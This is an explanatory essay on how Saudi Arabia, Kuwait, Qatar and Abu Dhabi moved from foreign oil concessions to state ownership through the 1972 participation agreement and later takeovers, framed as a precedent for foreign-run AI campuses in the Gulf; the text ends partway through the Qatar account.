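# Gulf oil nationalizations and participation agreements as a precedent for foreign-built AI campuses

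## What were the Gulf oil concessions, and why are they compared with AI campuses?

In the 1970s Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Abu Dhabi (the largest of the United Arab Emirates) took over the oil industries that Western companies had built on their territory. They did this mostly by negotiation, buying shares in stages and keeping the companies on as customers and contractors. Fifty years later, American technology firms run, or plan to run, large AI data centers in the same region, often with land, electricity and money from the host state (the country where the site is located). The oil takeovers are a regional precedent for what can happen to a foreign-built industry once the host state is able to run it.

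### The Saudi grant of 1933

A concession was a long-term grant that gave a foreign company the right to find, produce and sell a state's oil in return for payments. The Saudi concession began with a contract that the kingdom's finance minister and the Standard Oil Company of California (Socal) signed at the end of May 1933. It gave Socal the exclusive right for sixty years to explore for, extract, refine, transport and export oil from all of eastern Saudi Arabia, as far west as the edge of the Dahana desert. Time magazine later put the area at 320,000 square miles, larger than Texas. The contract's text is in the British Library's *Coll 6/48 'Oil'*, a file of British government papers.

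The state received little at first. Socal lent the state £30,000 in gold and paid £5,000 a year in rent until it found oil. After a discovery, the company would make two advances of £50,000 each, which it could recover from later royalties. The British Library text set the royalty, a payment on each unit produced, at four gold shillings a ton. The state also got a yearly ration of free gasoline and kerosene. In return, article 21 exempted the company from all direct and indirect taxes.

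Government agents could inspect the works and check how much oil the company produced, but the company decided how much to produce. King Abdul Aziz had asked for a minimum royalty of £200,000 a year to force Socal to produce in volume, according to *King 'Abd al-'Aziz' Negotiations with Concessionaire Oil Companies in Saudi Arabia* (Bin Salman, 2002). Bin Salman, a Saudi prince who was then deputy oil minister, writes with evident admiration for the king, but the final terms he lists include no such minimum. Article 23 of the contract required Americans to direct and supervise the enterprise and to hire Saudis "as far as practicable".

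The company also controlled the price of its oil. In the 1950s, the government and Aramco, which had taken over Socal's grant, went to arbitration over a shipping dispute. The tribunal ruled that the 1933 contract left Aramco free to sell its oil overseas on the terms it thought fit (TransLex, *ARAMCO-Award, ILR 1963, at 117 et seq*, 1963). It described the company's exclusive right as having "the character of a limited monopoly".

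Socal could end the contract at any time on thirty days' notice. The government could end it only for a few listed breaches, such as failing to pay an advance or to start drilling. For any other breach it had to seek damages, through arbitrators if the company disputed the claim. But under article 28, when the contract ended for any reason, the wells, roads and permanent buildings would become state property free of charge, and the state could buy the movable equipment at replacement value less depreciation. On the original terms, Saudi Arabia would have taken over the oilfields in 1993 anyway. The takeovers of the 1970s brought that date forward and changed what each side paid and kept.

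State shareholding was not a new idea in the kingdom either. According to Bin Salman, the king gave an earlier oil concession to a British syndicate in 1923 and withdrew it in 1928. It included an option for the state to buy 20 percent of the shares and a right to name one of six directors. Bin Salman also reports that a 1934 mining concession gave the state 15 percent outright.

### Who owned the companies

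Socal sold half of its Saudi concession to Texaco in 1936. Ten years later the two let in Standard Oil of New Jersey and the firm that became Mobil, which brought capital and large sales networks in Europe and the United States. All four were among the majors, the few large Western companies that held most Middle Eastern concessions and also owned refineries and filling stations. Bin Salman lists the shareholdings in Aramco, the Kuwait Oil Company and the Iraq Petroleum Company. The onshore companies in Abu Dhabi and Qatar had the same shareholders as the Iraq Petroleum Company.

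| Company | Owners around 1970 |
|---|---|
| Aramco (Saudi Arabia) | Standard Oil of California 30%, Texaco 30%, Standard Oil of New Jersey (later Exxon) 30%, Mobil 10% |
| Kuwait Oil Company | BP 50%, Gulf Oil 50% |
| Abu Dhabi Petroleum Company; Qatar Petroleum Company | BP 23.75%, Shell 23.75%, Compagnie Française des Pétroles 23.75%, Standard Oil of New Jersey and Mobil 23.75% together, the Gulbenkian interests 5% |

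Offshore, BP and the French company shared Abu Dhabi's main concession, and Shell held Qatar's.

This overlap weakened the host countries. Pappageorge (1973), in *The US Energy Crisis, the Multinational Oil Corporations*, a US Army War College paper, reported that eight corporations controlled about 80 percent of Middle Eastern and African oil output in 1971, while state companies controlled 8 percent. The corporations estimated their customers' total demand and told each petroleum minister how much oil they expected to take from his country. A minister could not play them off against each other, because they dealt with him as co-owners of a single local company.

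### Royalty, tax and the equal split

Under a royalty per ton, the state receives the same amount for each ton however much the company earns. This became a grievance as Saudi output climbed from 59,000 barrels a day in 1945 to 547,000 in 1950. Bin Salman puts the 1949 posted price, the official price for calculating taxes and royalties, at $1.80 a barrel. Production cost at most 20 cents and the royalty was 33 cents, which left the company $1.27. That would have meant a profit of about $220 million on the year's output, but he reports that Aramco made $115.1 million in net profit and paid the state $56 million. The posted price therefore probably overstated what Aramco earned, though the company still kept about twice what the state received.

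The Saudi king could cite better terms than Aramco's. Venezuela had secured an equal share of profits from its foreign oil companies in 1943, and in 1949 the independent oilman Paul Getty agreed to pay Saudi Arabia 55 cents a barrel, plus a quarter of net profits, for its half of a zone on the Kuwaiti border. In late 1950 the king decreed a 50 percent income tax on oil companies' profits, and Aramco signed an agreement accepting it on 30 December.

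Under this 50/50 split, the state received half the difference between the price and the cost, and the royalty counted towards that half. On the 1949 figures, the state would have received 80 cents a barrel, made up of the 33-cent royalty and 47 cents of tax. Actual receipts for 1950 were lower, at about $112 million, or some 56 cents a barrel. That was still double the 1949 total, while output had grown by about 15 percent. Iraq, Kuwait and Iran soon demanded the same terms.

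Calculating a tax on oil profits requires a price for the oil, but the major companies sold much of their crude to their own refineries, so no open market set a price for those sales. The tax was instead based on a "posted price" that the companies set themselves. When they cut it in 1959 and 1960, they also reduced the host governments' income, and the producing states responded by founding OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries.

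### Four kinds of takeover

Strictly, "nationalization" means the transfer of a private business to state ownership, though writers often use it for anything a state does to a foreign investor. In the Gulf, that transfer could happen in two ways. Two other kinds of state action shifted money or control without changing ownership.

Seizure by decree is the familiar form of nationalization. The government passes a law, takes the property and argues about compensation afterwards, as Iran did with its British concession in 1951 and Iraq did with the Iraq Petroleum Company in June 1972.

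In a negotiated purchase, the state contracts to buy part of an existing concession, which gives it a share in the assets, output and decisions. The oil industry called this participation, and the Gulf states adopted it in a 1972 agreement. *Issues Related To Foreign Sources Of Oil For The United States* (1974), a report to Congress by the General Accounting Office, listed participation agreements and nationalization as separate means by which producers were gaining control. In practice, a company could agree to sell because it feared nationalization by decree, and such a sale was not voluntary in the ordinary sense. Time magazine described Aramco as working "under the shadow of nationalization".

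The 1950 tax was a forced change of contract terms, since it contradicted the exemption in article 21. According to Time, Aramco's lawyers argued for two months that the decree broke the 1933 agreement, and the finance minister replied that even rich nations have to raise their taxes now and then. Aramco then offered the equal split in exchange for his written promise to demand no more than that, and for permission to pay partly in the currencies its customers used. The state's income doubled, but Aramco's owners kept all their shares and still decided how much oil to pump.

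Regulation can have the reverse effect, removing control while the owner keeps its shares and profits. In 1954 the Saudi government gave a company owned by the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis a thirty-year "right of priority" in carrying Saudi oil. Aramco would still have owned and sold the oil but could not have freely chosen how to ship it abroad. This was the shipping dispute that went to arbitration, and the government lost because the tribunal held that Aramco's exclusive right to transport and export oil covered the sea as well. A long series of small measures, on staffing, approvals or reporting for example, is harder to notice and contest than a single measure like this one, and can leave the owner deciding very little.

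### What an AI campus is

An AI campus is a site with its own large power supply and one or more data centers filled with AI chips, along with cooling equipment and network links. AI chips are specialized processors, mostly designed by Nvidia, that are used to train and run AI models. Builders measure a campus by its electricity. Stargate UAE, one of the best-known Gulf projects, is a one-gigawatt cluster, which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Exporting the chips requires a US government licence, which usually carries conditions. *If Compute is the New Oil*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the US government attached strict security and reporting requirements when it approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain in late 2025.

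Most customers rent computing over the network from an operator, the company that runs the systems day to day. The operator's software divides the chips among customers, starts and stops their jobs, controls who may log in and sends the bills. This is called cloud operation, and the company that does it may own neither the building nor the chips. Customers often use the chips to run a trained model, which consists largely of its weights, the many billions of numbers set by training. Because weights are data, anyone with a usable copy and enough suitable chips can run the model. An owner can also withhold the weights from a site or delete them remotely, whereas an oil company that left the Gulf had to leave the oil in the ground.

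American firms have come to the Gulf for electricity and capital. Data centers used 4.4 percent of US power in 2023, a share that CSIS expects to triple by 2028, and firms building in the United States face slow permits and crowded grids. Gulf states have cheap energy, lighter regulation, and money to invest in the industry. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), a Phenomenal World essay critical of the alliance, reports that the largest cloud companies expected to spend more than $800 billion in 2026. It also reports that Gulf funding for US-based AI companies grew fivefold in 2024, and that state-backed investors from Abu Dhabi and Qatar joined a $20 billion funding round for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. But data centers in the Gulf are also exposed to attack, and Iran bombed Amazon's in the Emirates and Bahrain during the 2026 war.

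### The comparison and its two conditions

Computing power, or "compute", is now often compared to oil. A State Department declaration on AI supply chains, which Qatar and the Emirates signed, opens with the statement that "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer from the Middle East Institute, treats compute as a foundational resource whose control is becoming a source of power between states, as control of oil was. CSIS notes that both industries need huge investment up front and long cooperation between firms and host countries, and that both are vulnerable to export controls and deliberate disruption. But oil is extracted at a site that one party can control, whereas compute depends on chips, software, energy and buildings that different parties control. CSIS concludes that an oil-style embargo would be hard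 to repeat with compute.

These comparisons are between two commodities. The essay in Phenomenal World comes closer to a history of the arrangements, tracing the Gulf's AI deals back to Socal's 1933 concession and to the investment of oil earnings on Wall Street after 1974. It focuses on how the region came to serve American power. Neither the essay nor CSIS considers how the host governments acquired the oil companies' shares, or whether they could acquire an AI campus the same way.

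That narrower comparison is between two foreign-run businesses, the oil concession and the AI campus. Under it, a Gulf state would buy into a campus in steps, with the American company's agreement, and keep the company on as supplier, contractor or customer. A state would attempt this only if it could run the business and would gain by taking it over.

Running the business takes more than keeping the machinery going. If Socal had given its thirty days' notice in the 1930s, the Saudi state would have acquired wells it could not operate and oil it could not sell. The arbitrators observed that the venture had depended chiefly on sales abroad, because demand inside Saudi Arabia was negligible. What a state would need to run a campus includes new chips and licences for them, software, engineers, and users willing to send their work to a site under Gulf control.

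In 1949, $115 million of oil profit went to four American companies, so the gain from a takeover was clear. A state hosting an AI campus may already own the buildings or hold shares in the tenant, in which case it would gain less from a takeover. The equipment also ages much faster than an oilfield. Phenomenal World estimates that newer chips will surpass today's best in five to seven years, so a state that waited twenty years to buy would be paying for the power supply, the halls, the customer contracts and whatever chips the operator had last been allowed to import.

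## How did the participation agreement of 1972 work?

Ahmed Zaki Yamani, who became Saudi oil minister and a director of Aramco in 1962, did more than anyone else to turn participation into a policy. According to *The Seven Sisters*, Sampson's history of the large oil companies, sitting on the board mostly showed Yamani how many important decisions the American owners made without him.

The Saudis already had a right to become shareholders, but only on paper. Article 32 of the 1933 concession allowed them to buy 20 percent of any shares that the company issued to the public, but the companies running the big Middle Eastern concessions were private and issued no such shares, as Stevens (1974) points out in *Joint Ventures in Middle East Oil 1957–1972*.

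### Yamani's case against nationalization

Many Arabs wanted to nationalize the companies outright. At the Arab Petroleum Congress of March 1967, the opponents of nationalization, led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, faced accusations of company bribery and CIA involvement, and they had no plan of their own. Abdullah al-Tariqi, Yamani's predecessor as Saudi oil minister and a leading advocate of nationalization, wrote that Arab oil had to keep flowing to its markets but that the existing agreements had to be "radically changed". A month after the congress, Yamani first outlined an alternative, in which the Saudi state oil company, Petromin, would form "some sort of partnership" with the companies in Aramco.

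Iran's experience was an obvious warning against nationalization. After Iran nationalized its oil in 1951, the major oil companies prevented it from selling more than a small amount. Its oil revenue fell almost to nothing, and a coup removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. But Yamani's main argument, in a 1969 paper, was about prices.

By the 1960s OPEC was strong enough to stop the companies from cutting the posted prices on which they paid tax, so the companies bore the loss when the market price of crude fell. According to Shell figures cited in *Public Interest, Private Profits* (Petrini, 2014), the majors' earnings in the Eastern Hemisphere fell from about 57 to 33 cents a barrel between 1960 and 1970, while the governments' income rose from 71 to 86 cents.

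The majors made most of their profit from producing crude, and any further discount came out of that profit, so they had good reason to hold up the price. Yamani argued that nationalization would turn them into ordinary buyers looking for the cheapest oil. Since the producing states had more capacity than the market needed, they would compete for these buyers and drive the price down. They would also no longer have a foreign company to tax at the posted price. The market was already weak. Stevens cites an estimate that the price of Gulf crude fell from $1.50 a barrel in 1960 to $1.23 in 1967.

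The producers could in theory have avoided such a price war by agreeing to limit their output. Stevens takes OPEC's failure to arrange this in the mid-1960s as a sign that a later attempt would also have failed. But Saudi Arabia was partly responsible for that failure. In a speech printed in the Middle East Institute's *World Energy Demands and the Middle East* (1972), Yamani said his government had vetoed an OPEC production plan in 1964 and had opposed the idea ever since.

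Yamani wanted the states to join the companies in the whole business, including refining and selling (the "downstream" part). A state that owned only a share of the wells would have to sell its crude on the open market, which would push down the price. If it also owned part of the refineries and filling stations, it could sell its oil through them without undercutting anyone. In Beirut in June 1968, he called for such a partnership on equal terms, leading to control over all oil operations within ten to twenty-five years. He warned the companies that they would suffer for any delay. A year later he told the Financial Times that participation would create a bond "indissoluble, like a Catholic marriage".

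OPEC took up the idea in mid-1968, when its Resolution XVI.90 declared that a government "may acquire a reasonable participation" in an existing concession. OPEC justified this by citing both a United Nations resolution on countries' rights over their natural resources and the change in circumstances since the contracts were signed. In 1971 Yamani persuaded most members to demand 20 percent immediately, rising in steps to 51 percent. The states would pay net book value, the assets' original cost minus depreciation. In *Sovereignty, State Participation*, Zakariya (1972), OPEC's former legal chief, ranked participation above every other issue, at least while the members could not agree on "more radical action".

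### From refusal to settlement

The companies had little reason to sell. In 1970 the US Department of Commerce estimated that the oil industry in the Middle East had net assets of $1.5 billion and made $1.2 billion a year from them, a return of 79 percent. A government that bought at net book value and kept the same profits would have recovered its money in about fifteen months.

The companies also had some practice bargaining as a group. In 1971 they set up a joint team under George Piercy of Exxon to negotiate over prices, supported by committees in New York and London. For the new talks, their lawyer, John McCloy, again obtained permission from the US antitrust authorities, and the companies renewed a promise to share oil with any company that a government singled out.

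Early in 1972 Yamani began negotiating with Aramco's president, Frank Jungers. Aramco offered the Saudis half of any future developments but no share of the existing fields, and Yamani quickly rejected the offer. Exxon's chief then called on President Nixon, who sent a message to Riyadh. Yamani was furious, and the next day he read out a statement from King Faisal warning the companies not to "oblige us to take measures" to bring about participation. On the eve of an emergency OPEC conference, Aramco "bowed to the inevitable", as Time's *Oil: Nationalization in Part* (1972) put it, and accepted in principle an immediate 20 percent state share.

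Negotiating the terms took several more months. In San Francisco the following month, Socal told Yamani that its share in Aramco was not for sale. The State Department supported the companies' claim that the Tehran agreement, a five-year price settlement signed in 1971, ruled out participation. In the end the department protested only about compensation at book value, and pointed out that OPEC members' future investments in the United States might receive the same treatment. The concession holders in Kuwait, Abu Dhabi and Qatar soon promised those states 20 percent.

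Yamani and ten oil companies agreed on a set of general principles in New York on 5 October 1972. He had negotiated for Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Iraq, according to *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Irwin to President Nixon*, written a few days later. Each state still had to work out an implementing agreement with its own concession holders. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi signed the general agreement on 20 December, Qatar on 4 January 1973 and Kuwait on 8 January, though Kuwait's National Assembly had yet to ratify it.

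Iraq did not sign. It had nationalized the Iraq Petroleum Company's northern fields in June, and it would pay only net book value for anything more it acquired, which was less than Yamani had agreed to pay. Irwin expected Iraq to attack the agreement but not to cause a crisis, because it was short of money and hoped for a Saudi loan. Iran had withdrawn earlier, arguing that it had owned its oil since 1951 and that the foreign companies there were only contractors.

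The settlement also left out much of what Yamani had argued for. On 30 September, five days before the agreement, he told the Middle East Institute's conference in Washington that owning 51 percent of the producing companies would not differ much from partial nationalization. For participation to bring stability, he said, the states' own oil companies also had to enter marketing. But the agreement only entitled each state to open discussions about the companies' downstream operations inside its borders. Stevens attributes this to the rise in oil prices after 1970, which meant that the states no longer feared having to sell crude in a falling market and the companies were eager to buy it from them.

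### From 25 percent to 51 percent

Each state acquired 25 percent of its concessions on 1 January 1973 and could then increase its share in five optional steps.

| Earliest date | State's share |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1973 | 25% |
| 1 January 1978 | 30% |
| 1 January 1979 | 35% |
| 1 January 1980 | 40% |
| 1 January 1981 | 45% |
| 1 January 1982 | 51% |

Other accounts give later dates for the majority share. The Press' *Gulf oil pact* (1972), a Reuters report from the week after the settlement, gives 1985, while The Press' *Gulf oil accord* (1972), from three weeks later, and Sampson both give 1983. The dates in the table come from an annex to the agreement, which Stevens reproduces, so 1982 is the most reliable date. Irwin's memorandum may explain some of the confusion, since it listed the date among the points the negotiators had "not yet" settled.

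The share covered the right to extract the oil, the oil produced and the production facilities. By default, the state would own a percentage of each directly, alongside the companies, but the parties could set up a jointly owned corporation instead. The existing concessions stayed in force, and any change to their terms needed the consent of both sides. For the first five years, the states would be minority partners with no right to a larger share.

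### What the states paid

The states and the companies bargained between two valuations of the concessions. The states wanted to pay net book value, which was low because many installations were old and the companies had written off much of their cost. The companies wanted a price based on the profits they expected from the oil still underground. A state that paid the full value of those profits would have gained nothing by buying.

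The two sides compromised on "updated book value", which was the book value of the production facilities and of exploration and development spending, multiplied by an index to allow for inflation since each investment. Neither side published how it had calculated the index, and at least one study found that the index exaggerated inflation. The companies received nothing for future production, as Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, noted at the time.

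A state could pay at once or in three annual installments of 30, 35 and 35 percent, with interest. The first column below lists the sums given in *Abu Dhabi to pay*, a Financial Times report (Johns, 1973). The second column, from Stevens, shows the cost per barrel a day of capacity acquired by the state.

| Country | Price of the first 25% | Price per daily barrel of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | close to $500 million | $351 |
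| Abu Dhabi | $152 million | $580 |
| Kuwait | $150 million | $200 |
| Qatar | about $71 million | $592 |

Stevens based the Abu Dhabi figure of $580 on an earlier estimate of $162 million, so the final cost was slightly lower. Kuwait paid about the same as Abu Dhabi for a share in three times as much oil. Johns explains that the companies had invested less in Kuwait relative to its output, and much earlier. Under this formula, a state paid least where the installations were old and the oil was easy to produce, even though such fields could be the most profitable.

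The price was low compared with what the states would earn. Abu Dhabi's oil minister expected participation to bring in an extra $226 million over three years, which would cover the compensation in about two years.

### Who sold the oil

A quarter share gave each state a quarter of the output, known as participation crude. In 1973 neither side was ready for the state to sell all of it, because the companies had already promised much of the oil to their refineries and customers, and the states had few buyers of their own. The agreement therefore provided for buy-back, in which the companies bought part of the state's oil at an agreed price.

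There were two kinds of buy-back oil. "Bridging" crude let the companies meet commitments they had made before the agreement. They could buy up to 75 percent of the state's oil this way in the first year, a share that would fall to nothing by the fourth. The companies also had to take "phase-in" crude, because the state might not yet be able to sell it. The limit was 15 percent of the state's oil in the first year, and it would rise to 70 percent in the fourth and then fall to 10 percent by the tenth.

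For example, in a field that produced 1,000,000 barrels a day in 1973, the companies owned 750,000 barrels and the state owned 250,000. If both sides used their full buy-back rights, the state sold 187,500 barrels back as bridging crude and 37,500 as phase-in crude. That left the state 25,000 barrels a day to market itself, or 2.5 percent of the field's output. The companies handled the other 97.5 percent, much as they had before.

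| Year | Bridging crude | Phase-in crude | Sold by the state itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 187,500 | 37,500 | 25,000 |
| 1974 | 125,000 | 75,000 | 50,000 |
| 1975 | 62,500 | 125,000 | 62,500 |
| 1976 | 0 | 175,000 | 75,000 |

These small percentages still meant a lot of oil in Saudi Arabia. Aramco's *A Review of Operations by the Arabian American Oil Company* puts the company's 1972 output at 5.73 million barrels a day, 27.5 percent more than the year before. Stevens calculates that with continued growth of 20 percent a year, Petromin would have had to find buyers for 175,000 barrels a day in 1973 and nearly a million in 1976.

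Each state negotiated its own buy-back prices. The bridging price was meant to be near the market price and the phase-in price a little lower. For Arabian Light, the main Saudi grade, the first prices were $2.05 and $1.97 a barrel. Kuwait got slightly better prices in return for guaranteeing that most of its share would go back through the companies for three years. BP and Gulf needed that oil because the Kuwaiti government's production cap of 3 million barrels a day prevented them from pumping more to replace it.

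The state gained the difference between the buy-back price and the tax and royalty it would have collected if the companies had owned the same oil. A. J. Meyer, a Harvard economist at the Washington conference, put Saudi income from tax and royalty at about $1.50 a barrel. At the Arabian Light prices, the state in the example would have gained about 54 cents on each barrel it sold back, or about $44 million a year before production costs. At the Saudi rate of compensation, its quarter of the field would have cost about $88 million. This rough calculation gives the same two-year payback that Abu Dhabi's minister expected.

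### What the states could decide

Article 6 gave each state the right to "take an active part" in management. An agreed number of partners would have to approve major decisions, including the sale of assets, spending, exploration and development programs, the choice of senior staff, and pay. The general agreement did not specify how many partners had to approve, or whether a minority partner could veto a decision. Stevens reports that the negotiators left this vague on purpose so that each country could make its own arrangement. Resources assumed that the companies would have the deciding voice until the state reached 51 percent.

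The rules on output were more definite. Each partner stated how much oil it wanted for the next three years, and the partners planned capacity to meet the total if they could. If there was not enough oil, they first cut the requests of any partner that had asked for more than its percentage share. A partner could have extra capacity built even if the others didn't want it, but paid a special price for the additional oil. The companies could therefore no longer hold back expansion that the state wanted. In exchange, the state had to pay its share of investment and running costs.

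The states may not have needed participation to increase their income. James Akins, an oil official at the State Department, told the Washington conference that they would get more money by keeping the concessions and raising taxes or posted prices. He thought they wanted participation to gain a say in running the industry. If so, a minority share with undefined voting rights gave them little say at first. According to the first Reuters report, their shares were to increase gradually so that they could acquire the necessary technical knowledge.

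### Why the companies accepted

Some oilmen thought participation was worse than nationalization. Sir David Barran of Shell called participation "intolerable" in April 1972. The consultant Walter Levy, who advised all the majors, had warned that Yamani's plan would make them completely subservient to the host governments. A company that had lost its wells could at least buy oil wherever it liked, while a partner had to stay on good terms with the state. But Shell had no Middle Eastern concession on the scale of Aramco's, so Barran had less to lose from nationalization.

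Aramco's owners cared more about access to Saudi oil than about owning all of it. They had approved plans to expand production to 13.4 million barrels a day by 1976 and perhaps 20 million by 1983, and they feared the Saudis would sell to other companies. Irwin explained the companies' acceptance of the terms in a similar way, telling Nixon that the compensation, "although not generous, is not confiscatory", and that the companies had secured fairly stable access to the oil they needed at reasonable prices. He also judged that they had done as well as their weak bargaining position allowed.

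The companies could also bear the cost. In the example of the million-barrel field, the state's gain of 54 cents on each barrel it sold back comes to about 12 cents a barrel when spread over all the oil the companies handled. *Resources* reports that payments to Gulf governments had risen by 38 cents a barrel between 1970 and 1971 alone. The companies could also expect to pass much of the increase on to their customers, as they had with earlier ones.

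Bob Dorsey, the chairman of Gulf Oil, complained that the other companies were agreeing to "inflated and irrational prices" for the state's crude because they were so anxious to keep control of it. Gulf had fewer outlets of its own than Exxon or Mobil, so it was more concerned about price. Meanwhile Mobil, which owned only 10 percent of Aramco, wanted a larger share of the buy-back oil and threatened to make a separate deal with the Saudis. Yamani could at last play the co-owners off against each other, using Mobil's threat to get better terms from its partners.

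The companies' main alternative was a deal like the one Libya was seeking. Libya had just bought half of the Italian company ENI's operation at net book value and was demanding the same from an American firm, Bunker Hunt. Irwin expected the larger companies to support Hunt, because if Libya paid so little, the Gulf states would have no reason to keep to the higher price they had just accepted.

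## How did a quarter share become full ownership?

The October 1972 agreement would not have given the Gulf states majority ownership of their oil industries until 1982. By the end of 1974, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi each owned 60 percent. By early 1977, three of them had taken the remaining 40 percent or agreed to buy it.

| State | First 25% | 60% | Full ownership | Known compensation |
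|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | Signed January 1973, never ratified | Signed January 1974 | Declared March 1975, settled December 1975 | $50.5 million for the last 40% |
| Qatar | January 1973 | 1974 | 1976 onshore, 1977 offshore | About $71 million for the first 25% |
| Saudi Arabia | January 1973 | Announced June 1974 | Agreed March 1976, effective 1980 | Close to $500 million for the first 25%; reportedly about $2 billion for the remainder |
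| Abu Dhabi | January 1973 | September 1974 | None; the companies kept 40% | $152 million for the first 25% |

### How one state's terms became the next state's demand

The companies had already seen this kind of escalation in their talks over prices. Early in 1970 Yamani asked Aramco's owners for an extra 9 cents a barrel, according to *Energy to the World* (McMurray, 2025), a history published by Aramco's American subsidiary. He said he could persuade the rest of OPEC to hold prices at that level if they agreed, but they refused. Libya then ordered foreign producers to cut output, and in September the American company Occidental agreed to pay more. The other companies in Libya followed, and the posted price there rose by 30 cents. In February 1971 the Gulf states won an increase of 35 cents at Tehran, almost four times what Yamani had first requested.

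A minister who had settled for 25 percent ownership was in a weak position at home once another Arab state took 51 percent. Some contracts provided for such comparisons. In 1961 Aminoil, a small American producer in Kuwait, promised to discuss new terms whenever governments in the Middle East generally began to receive greater benefits. The same issue arose over Kuwait's large concession in 1973. A British diplomatic file from that year, in the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *Oil affairs in Kuwait* (1973), covers whether to reopen the participation talks if Iran got a better deal than the Gulf states.

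### Libya and Iraq

The harshest terms came from outside the Gulf monarchies. Algeria took 51 percent of the French oil operations in the country in 1971, and Libya nationalized BP's share of a large field that December. (McMurray dates the Libyan takeover to 1972, but Irwin, writing to Nixon in October 1972, dated it to December 1971.) Iraq seized the Iraq Petroleum Company's northern fields in June 1972. In 1973 Libya nationalized Bunker Hunt, which it had been pressing for a half share, and then took 51 percent of Occidental's and Exxon's operations. Iraq seized the Exxon and Mobil shares in its southern fields in October 1973.

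A state needed savings to act like this. Irwin reported that Libya had more than $3 billion in foreign exchange. Iraq was short of money and had been under an austerity program since nationalizing. The companies could also sue anyone who bought the seized Iraqi oil, although in late 1972 they were holding back to keep the dispute quiet.

The companies had little protection once a government was willing to bear these costs. In the arbitration *LIAMCO v Libya* (1977), the Libyan American Oil Company complained that the government had gradually restricted its rights and then taken everything. It asked for its concession back or, failing that, about $208 million. Libya did not take part, and the tribunal held that restoring the concession was impossible.

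*Saudi Arabia's Aramco takeover* (Arab News, 2020) contrasts the Saudi purchase with the actions of Libya, Iraq and Iran, which it says "simply confiscated American assets without compensation". The contrast was less clear in Libya's case. Libya had paid the Italian company ENI net book value for half of its operation, and Time reported that Occidental kept its 49 percent under a pact with the government.

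Yamani used the radicals' example to present his own demand for participation as protection against nationalization, without having to threaten nationalization himself. According to McMurray, he warned the companies that nationalization was spreading around the world and that Saudi Arabia could not resist it alone. Jungers, Aramco's president, similarly understood participation to mean that the Saudis would become shareholders and "fight off the rest of the producing governments".

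But every takeover in Libya or Iraq also made a 25 percent share look like a poor bargain. By mid-1973, McMurray writes, some Arab governments were scoffing at the figure.

### October 1973

OPEC and the oil companies were due to discuss prices in Vienna in early October 1973. The producers wanted to double the posted price from about $3 to $6 a barrel, and the companies offered an increase of 45 cents. On 6 October, as the executives were arriving, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The talks failed, and on 16 October the Gulf producers met in Kuwait City and raised the price by 70 percent without the companies' agreement.

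Hansard (1974), the record of the British Parliament, gives the posted price of Arabian Light on three dates:

| Date | Posted price per barrel |
|---|---|
| 8 October 1973 | $3.01 |
| 26 October 1973 | $5.18 |
| 1 January 1974 | $11.65 |

The governments now set the price that determined the companies' taxes. In a typical instruction, Kuwait told Aminoil that any company that did not accept the new prices should stop producing.

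On 17 October the Arab producers agreed to cut output by 5 percent a month until the large consuming countries stopped supporting Israel, and they soon stopped all shipments to the United States. Iraq's delegate had wanted them to nationalize every American business in the Arab world, and he walked out when the others refused. Aramco carried out the Saudi embargo against its own country, and American senators accused it of disloyalty. Jungers was convinced that the kingdom would have nationalized the company if it had not complied.

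These events also weakened Yamani's old argument that nationalization would set off a price war. In the winter of 1973–74 buyers were short of oil and the states were setting the price themselves, so a price collapse seemed unlikely. In December Yamani told BusinessWeek that even a 51 percent share was "not satisfactory".

### Kuwait

The 1972 agreement first broke down in Kuwait's elected National Assembly. Many Kuwaitis already resented the Kuwait Oil Company's owners, BP and Gulf. According to Country Studies' *Oil Industry*, the two companies had rejected the emir's demand for a Kuwaiti on the board. The country's trade union federation objected to the 25 percent deal, and so many Assembly members wanted a larger share that the government could not get the deal ratified. By the end of 1973, British diplomats were reporting on a possible demand for 51 or even 100 percent, in another Arabian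 Gulf Digital Archive file titled *Oil affairs in Kuwait* (1973).

In December 1973 the Kuwaiti government announced that it would take 60 percent, and on 29 January 1974 it signed an agreement with BP and Gulf. Even this agreement divided the Assembly, whose economic and financial committee proposed rejecting it and reopening talks with the companies, according to the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's file on *Oil affairs in Kuwait* for 1974. The same file covers an auction of Kuwaiti oil at which the government refused all bids below the full posted price of $11.55 a barrel. Japan's trade ministry advised Japanese companies to offer no more than 93 percent of the posted price.

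The January agreement provided for a review before the end of 1979, but Kuwait waited only thirteen months. On 5 March 1975 its oil minister, Abdel Muttaleb al-Kazimi, announced in Algiers that the state was taking full control immediately and would discuss the terms with BP and Gulf the following week. The companies would receive net book value. Papers Past's *Oil fields taken by Kuwait*, a Reuters report from the time, adds that Kuwaiti sources could not explain what "with immediate effect" would mean in practice but insisted the talks would not change the decision.

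The talks took most of the year, and Time called them acrimonious. In December 1975 Kuwait paid $50.5 million for the remaining 40 percent and, by Time's account, became the first Arab country to fully own the company that produced its oil.

### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi

Saudi Arabia moved more slowly. It announced in June 1974 that it would raise its share of Aramco to 60 percent, backdated to 1 January, according to Historydraft's *Saudi Arabia announces that it will increase its participation in Aramco*. McMurray writes that the government considered this a reasonable compromise because other OPEC members were pressing for immediate, complete nationalization. The kingdom hoped to buy the remaining 40 percent by the end of the year, but the talks stalled, and in late 1975 Yamani and Aramco's four owners were still meeting secretly in London.

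They reached a deal in March 1976, and it took effect in 1980. Neither side ever disclosed the price. Arab News mentions speculation at the time that it was about $2 billion.

Aramco kept its American legal identity for eight more years, until a royal decree created the Saudi Arabian Oil Company, or Saudi Aramco, in November 1988. The company profile *Saudi Arabian Oil Company* describes this as "largely a cosmetic operation" that removed the last legal ties to a company registered in Delaware in 1944. The important dates for ownership are therefore 1974, 1976 and 1980 rather than 1988.

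Qatar took 60 percent of its two concessions in 1974. It completed the takeover of the onshore company in 1976 and of Shell's offshore fields in 1977.

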